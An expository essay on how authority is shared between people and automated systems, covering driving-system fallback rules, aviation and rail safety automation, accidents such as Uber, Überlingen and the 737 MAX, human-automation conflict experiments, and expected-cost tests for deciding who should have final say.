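The rules are set out in UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its *safety case* (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring of vehicles in use. This probably lets manufacturers match the fallback more closely to the situation, but it could also make a waiting period harder for outsiders to check than a fixed 10-second limit.

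Experts were still arguing about fallbacks two months before the vote. SAE, an engineering standards body, objected to draft guidance suggesting that a system without a fallback user could meet a lower standard when it stops. Its proposed wording, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would make systems with and without a fallback user aim to stop somewhere safe and in compliance with traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from the same series, recommended deleting an explanation of how the two kinds of system would differ, because the working group had not fully explored the question.

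China is more specific about where the car should stop. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 takes effect for new vehicle types in July 2027 and for all types a year later. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a car whose fallback user fails to take over must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The fallback user must still be able to intervene.

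In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules but warned against underestimating the demands on people who supervise such systems. It also thinks responsibility should not pass to the user while the machine is driving. That position is easier to defend if the fallback works without the user.

### Fighters, light aircraft and trains

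Three older kinds of system show how the fallback changes with the time available.

| System | What starts it | Time for the person to respond | How the person can cancel | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighters | The predicted flight path leaves only just enough room to recover | None after activation | Override by the pilot | The aircraft rolls upright and pulls up, then the pilot resumes |
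| Garmin Autoland | A button in the cabin, or signs that the pilot can't fly | Varies with the trigger and the aircraft | Disconnecting the autopilot | The aircraft lands and stops |
| Train vigilance device (German Sifa) | No pedal release for 30 seconds | 5 seconds of warnings | Operating the pedal | The train makes an emergency stop |

The US Air Force began using automatic ground-collision avoidance on its F-16s in 2014. The system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and intervenes only at about the last moment when a recovery will work. Its designers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and avoiding collisions third. They therefore accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes in return for fewer unwanted interventions. A fighter pilot who flies low on purpose would soon switch off a system that kept pulling the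 aircraft up.

In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor radioed him to recover but got no response. The system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, and the student came round. By 2019 Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. Such counts are more convincing than most claims about safety technology, because the recorded flight path shows where the aircraft was going. But working out how often the system intervened without need would require a count of all its activations.

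Pulling up is an unusually good fallback. It takes a few seconds, it is right in almost every case where the ground is that close, and the pilot can take over again right after. The machine doesn't have to determine whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or fixated on a target.

Landing an aircraft takes far longer and requires many more decisions. Autoland selects an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency over the radio, flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop. It was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers near Denver, Colorado. The aircraft had lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, and Autoland started automatically. An automated voice told air traffic control that the pilot was incapacitated.

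Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that both had put on oxygen masks and could have taken over. They chose to leave the system on and monitor it because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also mentioned that the pilots had to either keep all of the emergency system's help or cancel all of it. They couldn't, for instance, let it fly the plane while they took back the radio.

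The landing was therefore both a successful fallback and a false detection of incapacity. The false detection did little harm, because the emergency was real, the action was reasonable even for fit pilots, and they could cancel it. But it misled anyone on the ground. Autoland could not distinguish two pilots who had decided to let it continue from two who were unconscious, and the controllers planned for unconscious pilots.

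Trains can act on much weaker evidence, since a needless stop usually causes only a delay. The German Sifa requires the driver to release a pedal at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a lamp lights up, a warning sounds 2.5 seconds later, and the brakes come on after another 2.5 seconds. At 160 km/h, a train whose driver collapses just after operating the pedal travels about 1.6 kilometres before it begins to brake. US rules instead vary the interval with speed, setting it in seconds at 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour. The interval is 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph, so the train always covers two-thirds of a mile between checks.

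Neither interval is short enough for a driver who dozes off just before a sharp bend. In 2016 a tram overturned on a curve at Sandilands in south London, killing seven people. Investigators thought the driver had probably lost awareness briefly, perhaps in a microsleep. The tram had a safety device that required steady pressure on the control handle, but the device didn't apply the brakes. Shortening the intervals would mean more prompts, and drivers would answer them even more automatically. A system that compares the tram's speed with the limit for the bend avoids this problem because it doesn't have to detect whether the driver is alert.

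### The Uber crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. In *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, Lawless (2022) treats the car and its operator as a two-member team that failed to prevent the death. The operator was supposed to watch the road and intervene if the software made a mistake. The car was on its second lap of a fixed route, and watching a repeated route is monotonous.

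The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded its record of her earlier movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

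Even then the car didn't brake. To avoid hard braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay in which the software could check the hazard again and the operator could take over. The car gave no alert during that second. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also programmed the software not to brake hard if full braking could no longer prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator, who had been looking down at a phone, touched the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it.

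In effect, the fallback was to do nothing for one second and rely on the person. That could not work because Zhang and colleagues found an average response time of 2.14 seconds for drivers who must keep watching the road, so even an alert at the start of the 1.2-second interval would have come too late for most of them. An operator who was already watching could have seen Herzberg much earlier and braked, so the design depended entirely on the operator's continuous attention.

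Uber had done little to make sure the operator paid attention. Some months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera filmed the operator, but nobody routinely checked the recordings, and the car did not track her gaze or warn her when she looked away. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, which removed a fallback that needed no human response.

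The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone. It also cited Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. The operator deserves some of the blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber could expect that some operator would eventually look away, and it had left the car with no effective response when that happened.

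## What happens when human and machine disagree?

The Uber operator was looking away until it was too late, but even a person who is watching and responds in time can disagree with the machine. On the river, for example, the commander may order the drone to fly on while its software keeps it hovering over a shape in the water. How to settle the disagreement depends on what it is about.

### Facts, actions, goals and control

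A commander and a drone may disagree about the facts, as when the commander thinks a shape is a log and the drone's software has classified it as a swimmer. Better evidence, such as a thermal image, can settle this kind of disagreement.

The human and the machine may agree on the facts but not on what to do. For example, the drone and the commander both see the swimmer and expect the boat at the same time, but the drone proposes dropping the device and the commander thinks the device would get in the crew's way. Another picture of the swimmer won't help, because they disagree about what the drop would do.

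The human's and the machine's goals may also differ. The commander wants to look for a second victim, but the drone's instructions keep it with the first, so someone has to decide which goal takes priority.

The human and the machine may also disagree about who is in control, as when the commander steers left with a joystick and the navigation software steers right. Any of the other disagreements can lead to this one, as can a misunderstanding about who is flying.

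Disagreements about facts and disagreements about goals can look the same from outside. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais imagine two agents that both control an aircraft's altitude. In the first case, both aim for 5,000 feet, but one believes the aircraft is at 6,000 and the other believes it is at 4,000. In the second, they agree that it is at 4,000 feet, but one aims for 6,000 and the other for 2,000. In both cases, one agent climbs and the other descends. An observer who sees only the control inputs can't tell whether the agents need a better altimeter or a decision about the goal.

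Many differences can be left alone. *GHOST* (Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron), a study of pilots in a flight simulator, counts a difference as a conflict only if it matters to the mission or to safety. A pilot who uses a different flap setting from the planned one can still land, so that difference is not a conflict, but being unable to see the runway is.

Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) report in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* that there is little research on how to settle disagreements between human and machine. Their review suggests that operators commonly ignore the machine and rely on their own judgement. Operators then lose the benefit of the machine whenever its judgement is better, and they can't ignore it if it controls the function. Matthews and colleagues see promise in dialogue between person and machine, which could help with a search plan but takes longer than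 most collision warnings allow.

### Conflicts that nobody notices

A person and a machine can also work against each other without anyone realising it. Pizziol and colleagues describe a July 2011 test flight of Ressac, an uncrewed helicopter of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The helicopter was flying to its first waypoint when it began to rain, and a safety pilot took manual control. While bringing it in to land, he happened to fly over that waypoint. The software registered the waypoint as reached and moved on to the next part of the plan. When the rain stopped, the pilot switched the automation back on, and the helicopter headed for the second waypoint. The crew had expected it to resume the first leg, so they thought it had malfunctioned. None of the dozen or so other team members following the flight correctly interpreted what the helicopter was doing.

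Everyone had the right goal here, and the software followed its plan. But the software had no information about the switch that gave the safety pilot control, and the crew hadn't noticed that the software had moved to a later step in its plan.

Pilots call this kind of event an *automation surprise*. Pizziol and colleagues also analyse one on an MD-88 airliner. Setting a target altitude armed a function that would level the aircraft off there. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched to a mode that began the levelling and disarmed the first function, which was no longer needed. The pilot then selected a constant rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling mode. With neither active, the aircraft climbed through the target altitude. The pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm," but the function had armed, and his own later selection had cancelled the levelling.

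Designers can look for such traps before the aircraft flies. Pizziol and colleagues use a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move between states when certain conditions hold. One token stands for the autopilot's actual state and another for the state the pilot has reason to believe it is in. If the autopilot changes state without informing the pilot, only the first token moves. Any later step that requires the tokens to match can then never occur, and software can search the diagram for such steps.

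In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) tested this method on an autopilot they had designed. They used it to identify three traps, and ten pilots then faced all three in a simulator.

| What the autopilot did | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Climbed out of level flight because the aircraft was close to its maximum speed | Eight of the ten didn't notice, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft |
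| Disconnected because the aircraft was too fast, while the overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm | All ten noticed, but three handled it wrongly |
| Levelled off during a descent because the aircraft was close to its maximum speed | All ten noticed, but only one said he had understood why |

The diagram showed where a conflict could arise, but not whether pilots would miss it, mishandle it or merely be puzzled by it. A designer therefore needs both the analysis and the simulator.

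### Three degrees of authority

If the human and the machine can both control the same thing, the system needs a rule for which one does. Tessier and Dehais distinguish three degrees of authority over a resource such as a drone's steering. With *access*, a party can use the steering when it is free. With *pre-emptability*, it can take the steering from the other party at any time. With a *control guarantee*, it can keep the steering without the other party taking it back.

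Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, set out how the two parties' degrees combine. Applied to the river, their scheme looks like this:

| Commander has | Drone has | If both want to steer | Who is sure of keeping control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-emptability | No access | Only the commander can, even when not using the controls | The commander |
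| Pre-emptability | Access | The commander can take over at once; the drone must wait | The commander |
| Access | Access | Whoever is steering continues until they let go | Either, once in control |
| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Each can take control back from the other | Neither |

The last column follows from the first two because a party's control is guaranteed only when the other party can't pre-empt it. If a designer lets both parties intervene, neither has guaranteed control.

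In the last row, the commander and the drone may keep taking control from each other without end. Suppose each side takes over whenever its own goal is unmet and the other side has control. Each takeover then triggers another. The exchange ends only if one side gives up its goal or loses the power to take over, or if something outside the dispute stops it, such as a dead battery or a crash.

Giving both sides only access prevents this, but then neither can rescue the other. For example, a commander who fainted with a hand on the joystick would keep control of the drone.

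Mercier and colleagues propose a program on the robot that detects when two users are using something only one can use at a time. If the operator has priority, the program requests a new plan from the robot's planner that leaves the steering to the operator and still reaches the robot's goals, if possible. This requires the robot to detect that somebody else is steering. Ressac's software could not have done this because it could not detect the safety pilot's switch.

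### Fighting a robot for the joystick

Researchers deliberately provoked such a dispute in the ISAE experiment that tested a detector for attentional tunnelling. *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) reports results for 13 defence staff who had operated robots before. Each worked in a closed room, supervising a real ground robot outdoors. The robot drove itself to an area and found a target. The operator then took over with a joystick to read short messages on the target's two sides, which meant bringing the camera within 1.5 metres.

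During this close work, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot set off for base. The operator could override the robot, but only while using the joystick. The screen showed the change in three ways: the battery icon turned orange with a "low battery" message, the control mode flashed twice as it changed to "supervised", and the mission display changed to "back to base". In training, every operator had practised this event once and learned to let the robot go immediately.

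Nine of the 13 kept steering back to the target. They said afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had noticed none of the signs, although they had 50 seconds to do so. The other four quickly noticed the signs and let the robot go.

| During the battery failure | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate above resting level | 16.8 beats per minute | 3.2 beats per minute |
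| Share of viewing time on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Areas of the screen looked at, out of nine | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Looked at the battery icon | None | All |

Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict caused stress and narrowed the operators' attention. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it groups people by what they did. Someone who notices the battery and releases the joystick has no reason to stay tense or stare at the video. The nine had also been looking at the video more and more since the start of the mission, before any conflict, and no control group did the same task without a battery failure. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle in which conflict narrows attention and narrow attention prolongs the conflict. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that people absorbed in a hard task missed three small changes on a screen.

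An earlier account by Mercier and colleagues makes the role of attention even less clear. Ten of its 14 participants persisted. Seven of those ten had looked at one or more of the signs, and one had looked at the battery icon. The four who succeeded took 6, 10, 18 and 35 seconds to understand what was happening, and each had looked at the battery icon and at least one other sign. Looking at a sign was evidently not enough to understand it. Using an eye tracker to check for a glance at "back to base" would have wrongly suggested that several people understood the situation.

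Gaze alone would therefore be a poor way to detect the state. Adding heart rate did not let Tessier and Dehais's detector distinguish the two kinds of operator during the conflict, and heart rate changes too slowly to reveal much within a few seconds. The four successful operators had lower heart rates and looked at more of the screen even before the failure, so a system might one day predict who will get stuck, but four people are too few to show that it can.

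### Taking the picture away

If people miss alarms because they can't take their attention off something else, adding another alarm may not help. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) used the same robot and task to try what they call a *cognitive countermeasure*, which briefly removes information instead. When the battery failed, the video disappeared from the screen for one second, then an explanation appeared in its place for three. The video returned with the explanation over it for another three seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

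Without it, 8 of 12 operators persisted. With it, all 11 understood the failure and 10 let the robot go. The other operator thought the battery had enough charge left and deliberately carried on. Tessier and Dehais later reported that 9 of the 11 let the robot go and that the other two thought they had time. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, a difference as large as the first would arise by chance about 1% of the time, and one as large as the second about 4%, so the effect is probably real with either count.

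The cause of the effect is less certain. The countermeasure combined a blank screen, a clear explanation in the middle of the operator's view and a robot that had stopped pulling away. No group got the explanation without the blank screen, so the explanation may account for most of the effect. Nine of the 11 looked elsewhere within a second of the video disappearing, which suggests that removing it helped. The experimenters also sent the countermeasure to everyone at the right moment, whereas a working system would have to detect both the conflict and the operator's state.

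An earlier test, in the GHOST simulator, had a similar result. Pilots were to land at an airfield in fog, but the safe choice was to fly back to another airport. None of the seven who flew without a countermeasure turned back. Four crashed, and three happened to find a gap in the fog. For 12 others, an experimenter briefly replaced the instrument they were watching with a message, and nine turned back. Two of the remaining three said they had ignored the message on purpose to try out the simulator. The third was on his fifth circuit of the airfield and said he hadn't noticed it.

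The wording of the message also affected how pilots responded. Dehais and colleagues found that pilots mistook "Don't land" for a simulator fault, but acted at once on "Fly back to Blagnac", which told them what to do instead.

Blanking a display can itself be dangerous, so Dehais and colleagues would reserve it for serious hazards when ordinary alerts have failed. Neither experiment tested the countermeasure with a wrong message. The battery really was low in the scenario and the fog really was dangerous, so success meant doing what the message said. Because the countermeasure makes people more likely to take in the machine's message, it would have persuaded operators to abandon a useful mission if the battery sensor had been faulty.

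### Four famous cases

In real operations, either side may be the one that is wrong. Four well-known cases ended in different ways.

| Case | The machine's output | What the people did | Who was right | Time available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Told one crew to climb and the other to descend | One crew followed a controller and descended | The machine | 36 seconds |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Repeatedly pushed the nose down | Pulled and trimmed it back up | The pilots | Minutes in all, seconds for each push |
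| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Reported five American missiles | Stanislav Petrov reported a false alarm | Petrov | Minutes |
| Patriot, 2003 | Classified friendly aircraft as missiles | Fired | Neither | About a minute for the first aircraft |

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens, with a warning system out of service for maintenance, and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the two aircraft's TCAS units, which coordinate opposite manoeuvres by data link, issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

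The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had instructions from both TCAS and the controller, discussed them, and followed the controller, who repeated his order. He didn't know what instructions TCAS had given either crew, and TCAS had no information about his order.

His order was late, but it could have worked. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, so they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart if the Boeing had stayed level. They would also have been safe if both crews had followed TCAS. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. In such a case, having a rule that everybody follows may matter more than whether the controller or TCAS gives better instructions.

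The German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. A captain in Japan had also followed the controller instead of TCAS in January 2001, when two airliners nearly collided.

The International Civil Aviation Organization tightened its procedures in 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse its instructions when one aircraft does not comply, and airliners in European airspace have had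 to use the improved version since the end of 2015.

A clear rule doesn't guarantee compliance. In 2007, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory published radar data from the Boston area on how pilots responded to instructions to climb. Only 13% reacted as quickly and strongly as the designers had assumed. Most of the others moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and about a quarter moved in the opposite direction. Some of these pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and thought the climb unnecessary. The data are too old to show how often pilots comply today, but they show that several years after Überlingen, pilots were complying less well than the designers had assumed.

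### The 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Cleland-Huang and colleagues call these crashes a tug-of-war that the system's designers had provided no way to detect or stop.

The software, MCAS, was meant to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It used one angle sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a falsely high reading. The pilots could feel the nose going down but faced several conflicting warnings. Lion Air's crew had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

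A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them if the sensor still read high. Each activation could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees, regardless of earlier activations. If a pilot reversed only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the remaining half degrees would add up to 4 degrees after eight activations. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it, but the first officer took over near the end and made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived.

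The pilots could stop the exchange permanently with two cutout switches that disconnected the electric trim. A Lion Air crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. But the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. The Ethiopian crew used them, then couldn't turn the manual trim wheel at high speed. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

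The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign of MCAS in November 2020. The system now compares both angle sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Two sensors aren't enough to identify which one is wrong, but the aircraft can fly without MCAS. If the sensors agree, MCAS can act only once for each steep-angle event and can't act again until it receives normal readings, so a reading that stays falsely high can't restart it. Its movement of the tail is also limited so that the pilots can hold the nose up with the control column alone, even if both sensors fail in the same way.

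### Petrov

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983, when satellite data indicated one American missile launch and then four more. No public investigation report exists, and the story comes mainly from Petrov himself and from a retired Soviet general, Yury Votintsev.

Petrov knew that the system was new, and he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed the warning. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds were about even. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Soviet engineers reportedly changed the system afterwards to check its warnings against a satellite in a different orbit.

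Petrov had to decide whether to pass on a warning or reject it, and others would have decided whether to launch. The claim in many accounts that he prevented a nuclear war is therefore uncertain. He did know what an attack would probably look like, information that the satellite software did not use.

### Patriot

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

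In these cases, the people and the machine agreed. The British inquiry found that the Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed, and that the battery had poor contact with other units that might have recognised the aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly and to trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew formally made the final decision, but they had little independent information to base it on.

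In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force, which advises the Pentagon, recommended more human oversight of Patriot's automatic functions, better identification of friendly aircraft and better communication between units. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units. There may have been millions of encounters, enough to make even a very rare error likely.

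### What the famous cases leave out

People remember these cases because they ended in disaster or seemed to prevent one. They can show how a conflict develops and which rules were missing, but not how often either side is right.

Suppose that pilots overrule a system 1,000 times and are right in 900 of them. One in ten of their wrong decisions leads to an accident, and none of their right ones do. Investigators then have ten accidents to study, and the pilot was wrong in every one. Someone who read only their reports might take away the pilots' authority to overrule the system, even though the pilots were usually right. Stories of heroic rescues have the opposite effect and make pilots' judgment look better than it is.

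Ordinary conflicts look much less dramatic. Dutch pilots surveyed for *Automation surprise* (2017) reported being surprised by the automation about three times a year on average. Fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex autopilot modes and during duty periods of over eight hours. The survey can't show who was right in a disagreement, since a surprised pilot may have misunderstood an autopilot that was working correctly. To find out, an airline would have to record the disagreements that ended harmlessly and establish afterwards which side had been right. It would also need to check a sample of agreements, because a record of disagreements alone would miss errors like Patriot's.

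## Who should have the last word?

A car or a drone needs a rule for settling disagreements before anyone knows who is right, so even a complete record of past disagreements would not settle the next one. A party has *final authority* over a decision if the other party can't override it while the system is running. A party can act first without having final authority. For example, if a car brakes by itself but the driver can cancel the braking, the driver has final authority.

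Researchers and engineers have defended three rules: the person always has final authority, the machine has it in certain defined emergencies, and who has it depends on the situation.

### The case for the person

Charles Billings of NASA made the best-known defence of human authority in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), which proposed guidelines for automation that stays subordinate to the pilots. The principle, as Inagaki sums it up, is that the human bears ultimate responsibility for safety and must therefore be in command.

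Authority and responsibility belong together, because it would be unfair to hold a captain responsible for an aircraft that the captain can't control. But both could go to someone other than the captain. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) describes such a proposal for road vehicles by the English and Scottish Law Commissions. The organisations that supply and maintain the driving system would be responsible for a vehicle that counts as autonomous, and the driver would be responsible for any other vehicle.

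A better argument for human authority is that designers can't foresee everything. Billings mentions accidents in which the automation worked as designed but was in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances, such as the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 on its approach to Bangalore in 1990. The machine can't detect a fault in such a case because there is none, but a pilot may still notice that the aircraft is sinking too fast.

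However, the crew at Bangalore had the power to add thrust and used it too late. Authority helps only if the person notices the problem in time. Billings therefore wanted automation to be predictable, comprehensible and informative as well as subordinate. Following his advice means giving the pilot a clear view of what the machine is doing as well as an override.

### The case for the machine in an emergency

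When only a second or two remains, a person's final authority may be useless. The Uber operator had full authority over the brakes but didn't use them until after the impact. Inagaki and Sheridan ask whether a machine that detects that a person is responding too late should do nothing because nobody has given it an order. They also ask whether it should allow a clearly inappropriate action by assuming the person must have a good reason.

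In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) recommends automating well-practised physical tasks when uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. People need about half a second just to turn a decision into movement, and she cites evidence that cars with radar can brake much more effectively than a human. But she points out that it is extremely hard for driverless cars to follow a traffic officer's gestures.

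Machine authority is therefore best suited to a narrow set of cases, in which the machine can measure the danger well, one action is nearly always right, and the action is over quickly. Pulling a fighter jet away from the ground meets all three conditions. Dropping a flotation device beside a rescue boat does not, because the right action depends on where the boat is and what its crew can see.

Giving humans final authority also gives it to people with bad intentions. An override that lets a pilot correct the software also lets a suicidal pilot fly into a mountain. Because machines are poor at judging intent, nobody can build an override that works only for well-intentioned pilots.

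The weakness of this position is that the machine usually determines whether the defined emergency exists. On the 737 MAX, a false sensor reading was enough to make the system respond to an emergency that did not exist.

### The case for authority that moves

Inagaki and Sheridan argue that the human should have final authority in some situations but not in others. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, summarise an observation from a 2004 book by Degani that supports this view. Switching off the automation in an emergency has sometimes led to disaster because the person recovered too slowly or did the wrong thing. Leaving it on has also led to disaster because the automation could not cope, so no fixed rule would have prevented both kinds of failure.

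Inagaki describes a car that shifts authority from the driver to itself in steps. It first helps the driver to see and understand the traffic, then gives a warning if the driver's behaviour doesn't fit the traffic. It takes control only if the mismatch continues or too little time is left for the driver to deal with it.

If authority can be transferred, the person must always know who has it. Each transfer can cause the kind of surprise the Ressac crew had when their helicopter flew to the wrong waypoint. Someone also has to write the rule for transferring authority. If the car decides when the driver has run out of time, the car has the last word at that moment, even if the driver has it for the rest of the journey.

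One way to keep a person responsible is to set the machine's limits in advance. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* uses *authorised power* to mean the actions a part of the system may take without referring to its superior. A commander could authorise the drone to follow a swimmer and fly lower, but not to drop anything. The commander then answers for these limits, but has to choose them before knowing where the swimmer or the boat will be.

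### A test based on expected cost

A calculation can help determine whether a person or a machine should decide. For tasks that require detecting a failure, *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes comparing the expected cost of relying on the person with that of relying on the machine.

The test needs the following quantities:

- *p*, the probability that there is a failure
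- *m*, the probability that a party misses a failure when there is one
- *f*, the probability that a party gives a false alarm when there is none
- *C*(miss), how much worse it is to miss a failure than to detect it
- *C*(false), how much worse it is to give a false alarm than to rightly do nothing

A party's expected cost per decision is the expected cost of its misses plus that of its false alarms:

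p × m × C(miss) + (1 − p) × f × C(false)

The machine is the better choice if its expected cost is lower than the person's. If it misses fewer failures but gives more false alarms, this condition becomes:

C(miss) / C(false) > [(1 − p) / p] × [f(machine) − f(person)] / [m(person) − m(machine)]

The right-hand side is the number of extra false alarms the machine raises for each miss it avoids. If a miss is worse than that many false alarms, the machine should decide. When one party has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, that party should decide, and there is no need to estimate how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

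In this invented example, failures occur in 0.1% of cases. The person misses 5% of failures and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the other cases. The machine misses 10% of failures and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other cases. In a million cases, 1,000 of them failures, the person misses 50 and gives 999 false alarms, while the machine misses 100 and gives 9,990 false alarms. The person makes fewer errors of both kinds and so should decide, whichever kind does more harm.

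### When the person is too late

That comparison assumes that the person answers in time. Lateness is not one of the quantities that Sheridan and Parasuraman's test requires, so what follows is an extension of it. A correct answer that arrives too late does as much harm as a miss. If the person is late with probability *L*, the miss rate becomes:

L + (1 − L) × m(person)

If the person is late 20% of the time, they fail to deal with 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%, of the 1,000 failures. That is 240 failures, compared with the machine's 100. Choosing the machine avoids 140 misses but adds 8,991 false alarms, about 64 for each miss avoided. The machine is therefore the better choice if a miss does more than about 64 times as much harm as a false alarm.

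How often a person is late depends mainly on the time allowed. The next table uses the response times from the earlier waiting example, where the median was 4 seconds, and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Time allowed | Person is too late | Missed or too late | The machine is preferable if a miss costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 s | 76% | 77% | 13 false alarms |
| 5 s | 29% | 33% | 40 false alarms |
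| 7 s | 9% | 14% | about 250 false alarms |
| 9 s | 2% | 7% | No ratio is high enough |

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the machine should decide when there are 3 or 5 seconds available, and the person should decide when there are 7 or 9. The choice changes even though neither has become better or worse at judging failures, which is probably the clearest argument for letting authority depend on the situation.

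The relative harm of misses and false alarms can also reverse who should have the last word. For a flotation device, a miss may be hundreds of times worse than a false alarm. But in Petrov's case, a false alarm could have contributed to a nuclear war, so even a person who was often late would have been the better choice.

The result depends heavily on how common failures are. With the person late 20% of the time, the break-even ratio is 6 if failures occur in 1% of cases, 64 if they occur in 0.1%, and 640 if they occur in 0.01%. Designers should measure the failure rate if they can, because people are poor at estimating it by intuition. Sheridan and Nadler report that people tend to treat very small probabilities as the same, even when they differ by orders of magnitude.

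An expected-value test also treats many small harms as equal to one large harm if the totals match. People who dread rare disasters may not accept this. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria for such choices.

### A driver who does not brake

A car can leave the driver alone, give a warning, or take control. Inagaki and Sheridan use probability theory to compare warnings with automatic action.

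In the braking example, the car ahead slows hard and the driver does nothing. The computer checks whether the traffic is dangerous. If it classifies the traffic as dangerous, it checks whether the driver is braking. If it detects no braking, it warns the driver or brakes. It can be wrong at either check.

In the formulas below, "detects danger" is the probability that the computer recognises a dangerous situation when there is one. "Detects inaction" is the probability that it recognises inaction when the driver is doing nothing.

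Crash prevented by a warning = detects danger × detects inaction × driver heeds the warning

Crash prevented by automatic braking = detects danger × detects inaction

Suppose the computer detects 95% of dangers and 99% of inactive drivers, and that 70% of drivers heed a warning in time. A warning then prevents about 66% of crashes (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.7), and automatic braking prevents about 94% (0.95 × 0.99). Automatic braking can't do worse than a warning in this model, because it doesn't depend on the driver responding in time.

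Both methods also intervene needlessly, and equally often. This happens when the computer detects a danger that isn't there and correctly registers that the driver isn't braking. A needless warning is annoying and may make the driver distrust the system, while needless hard braking may cause a rear-end crash.

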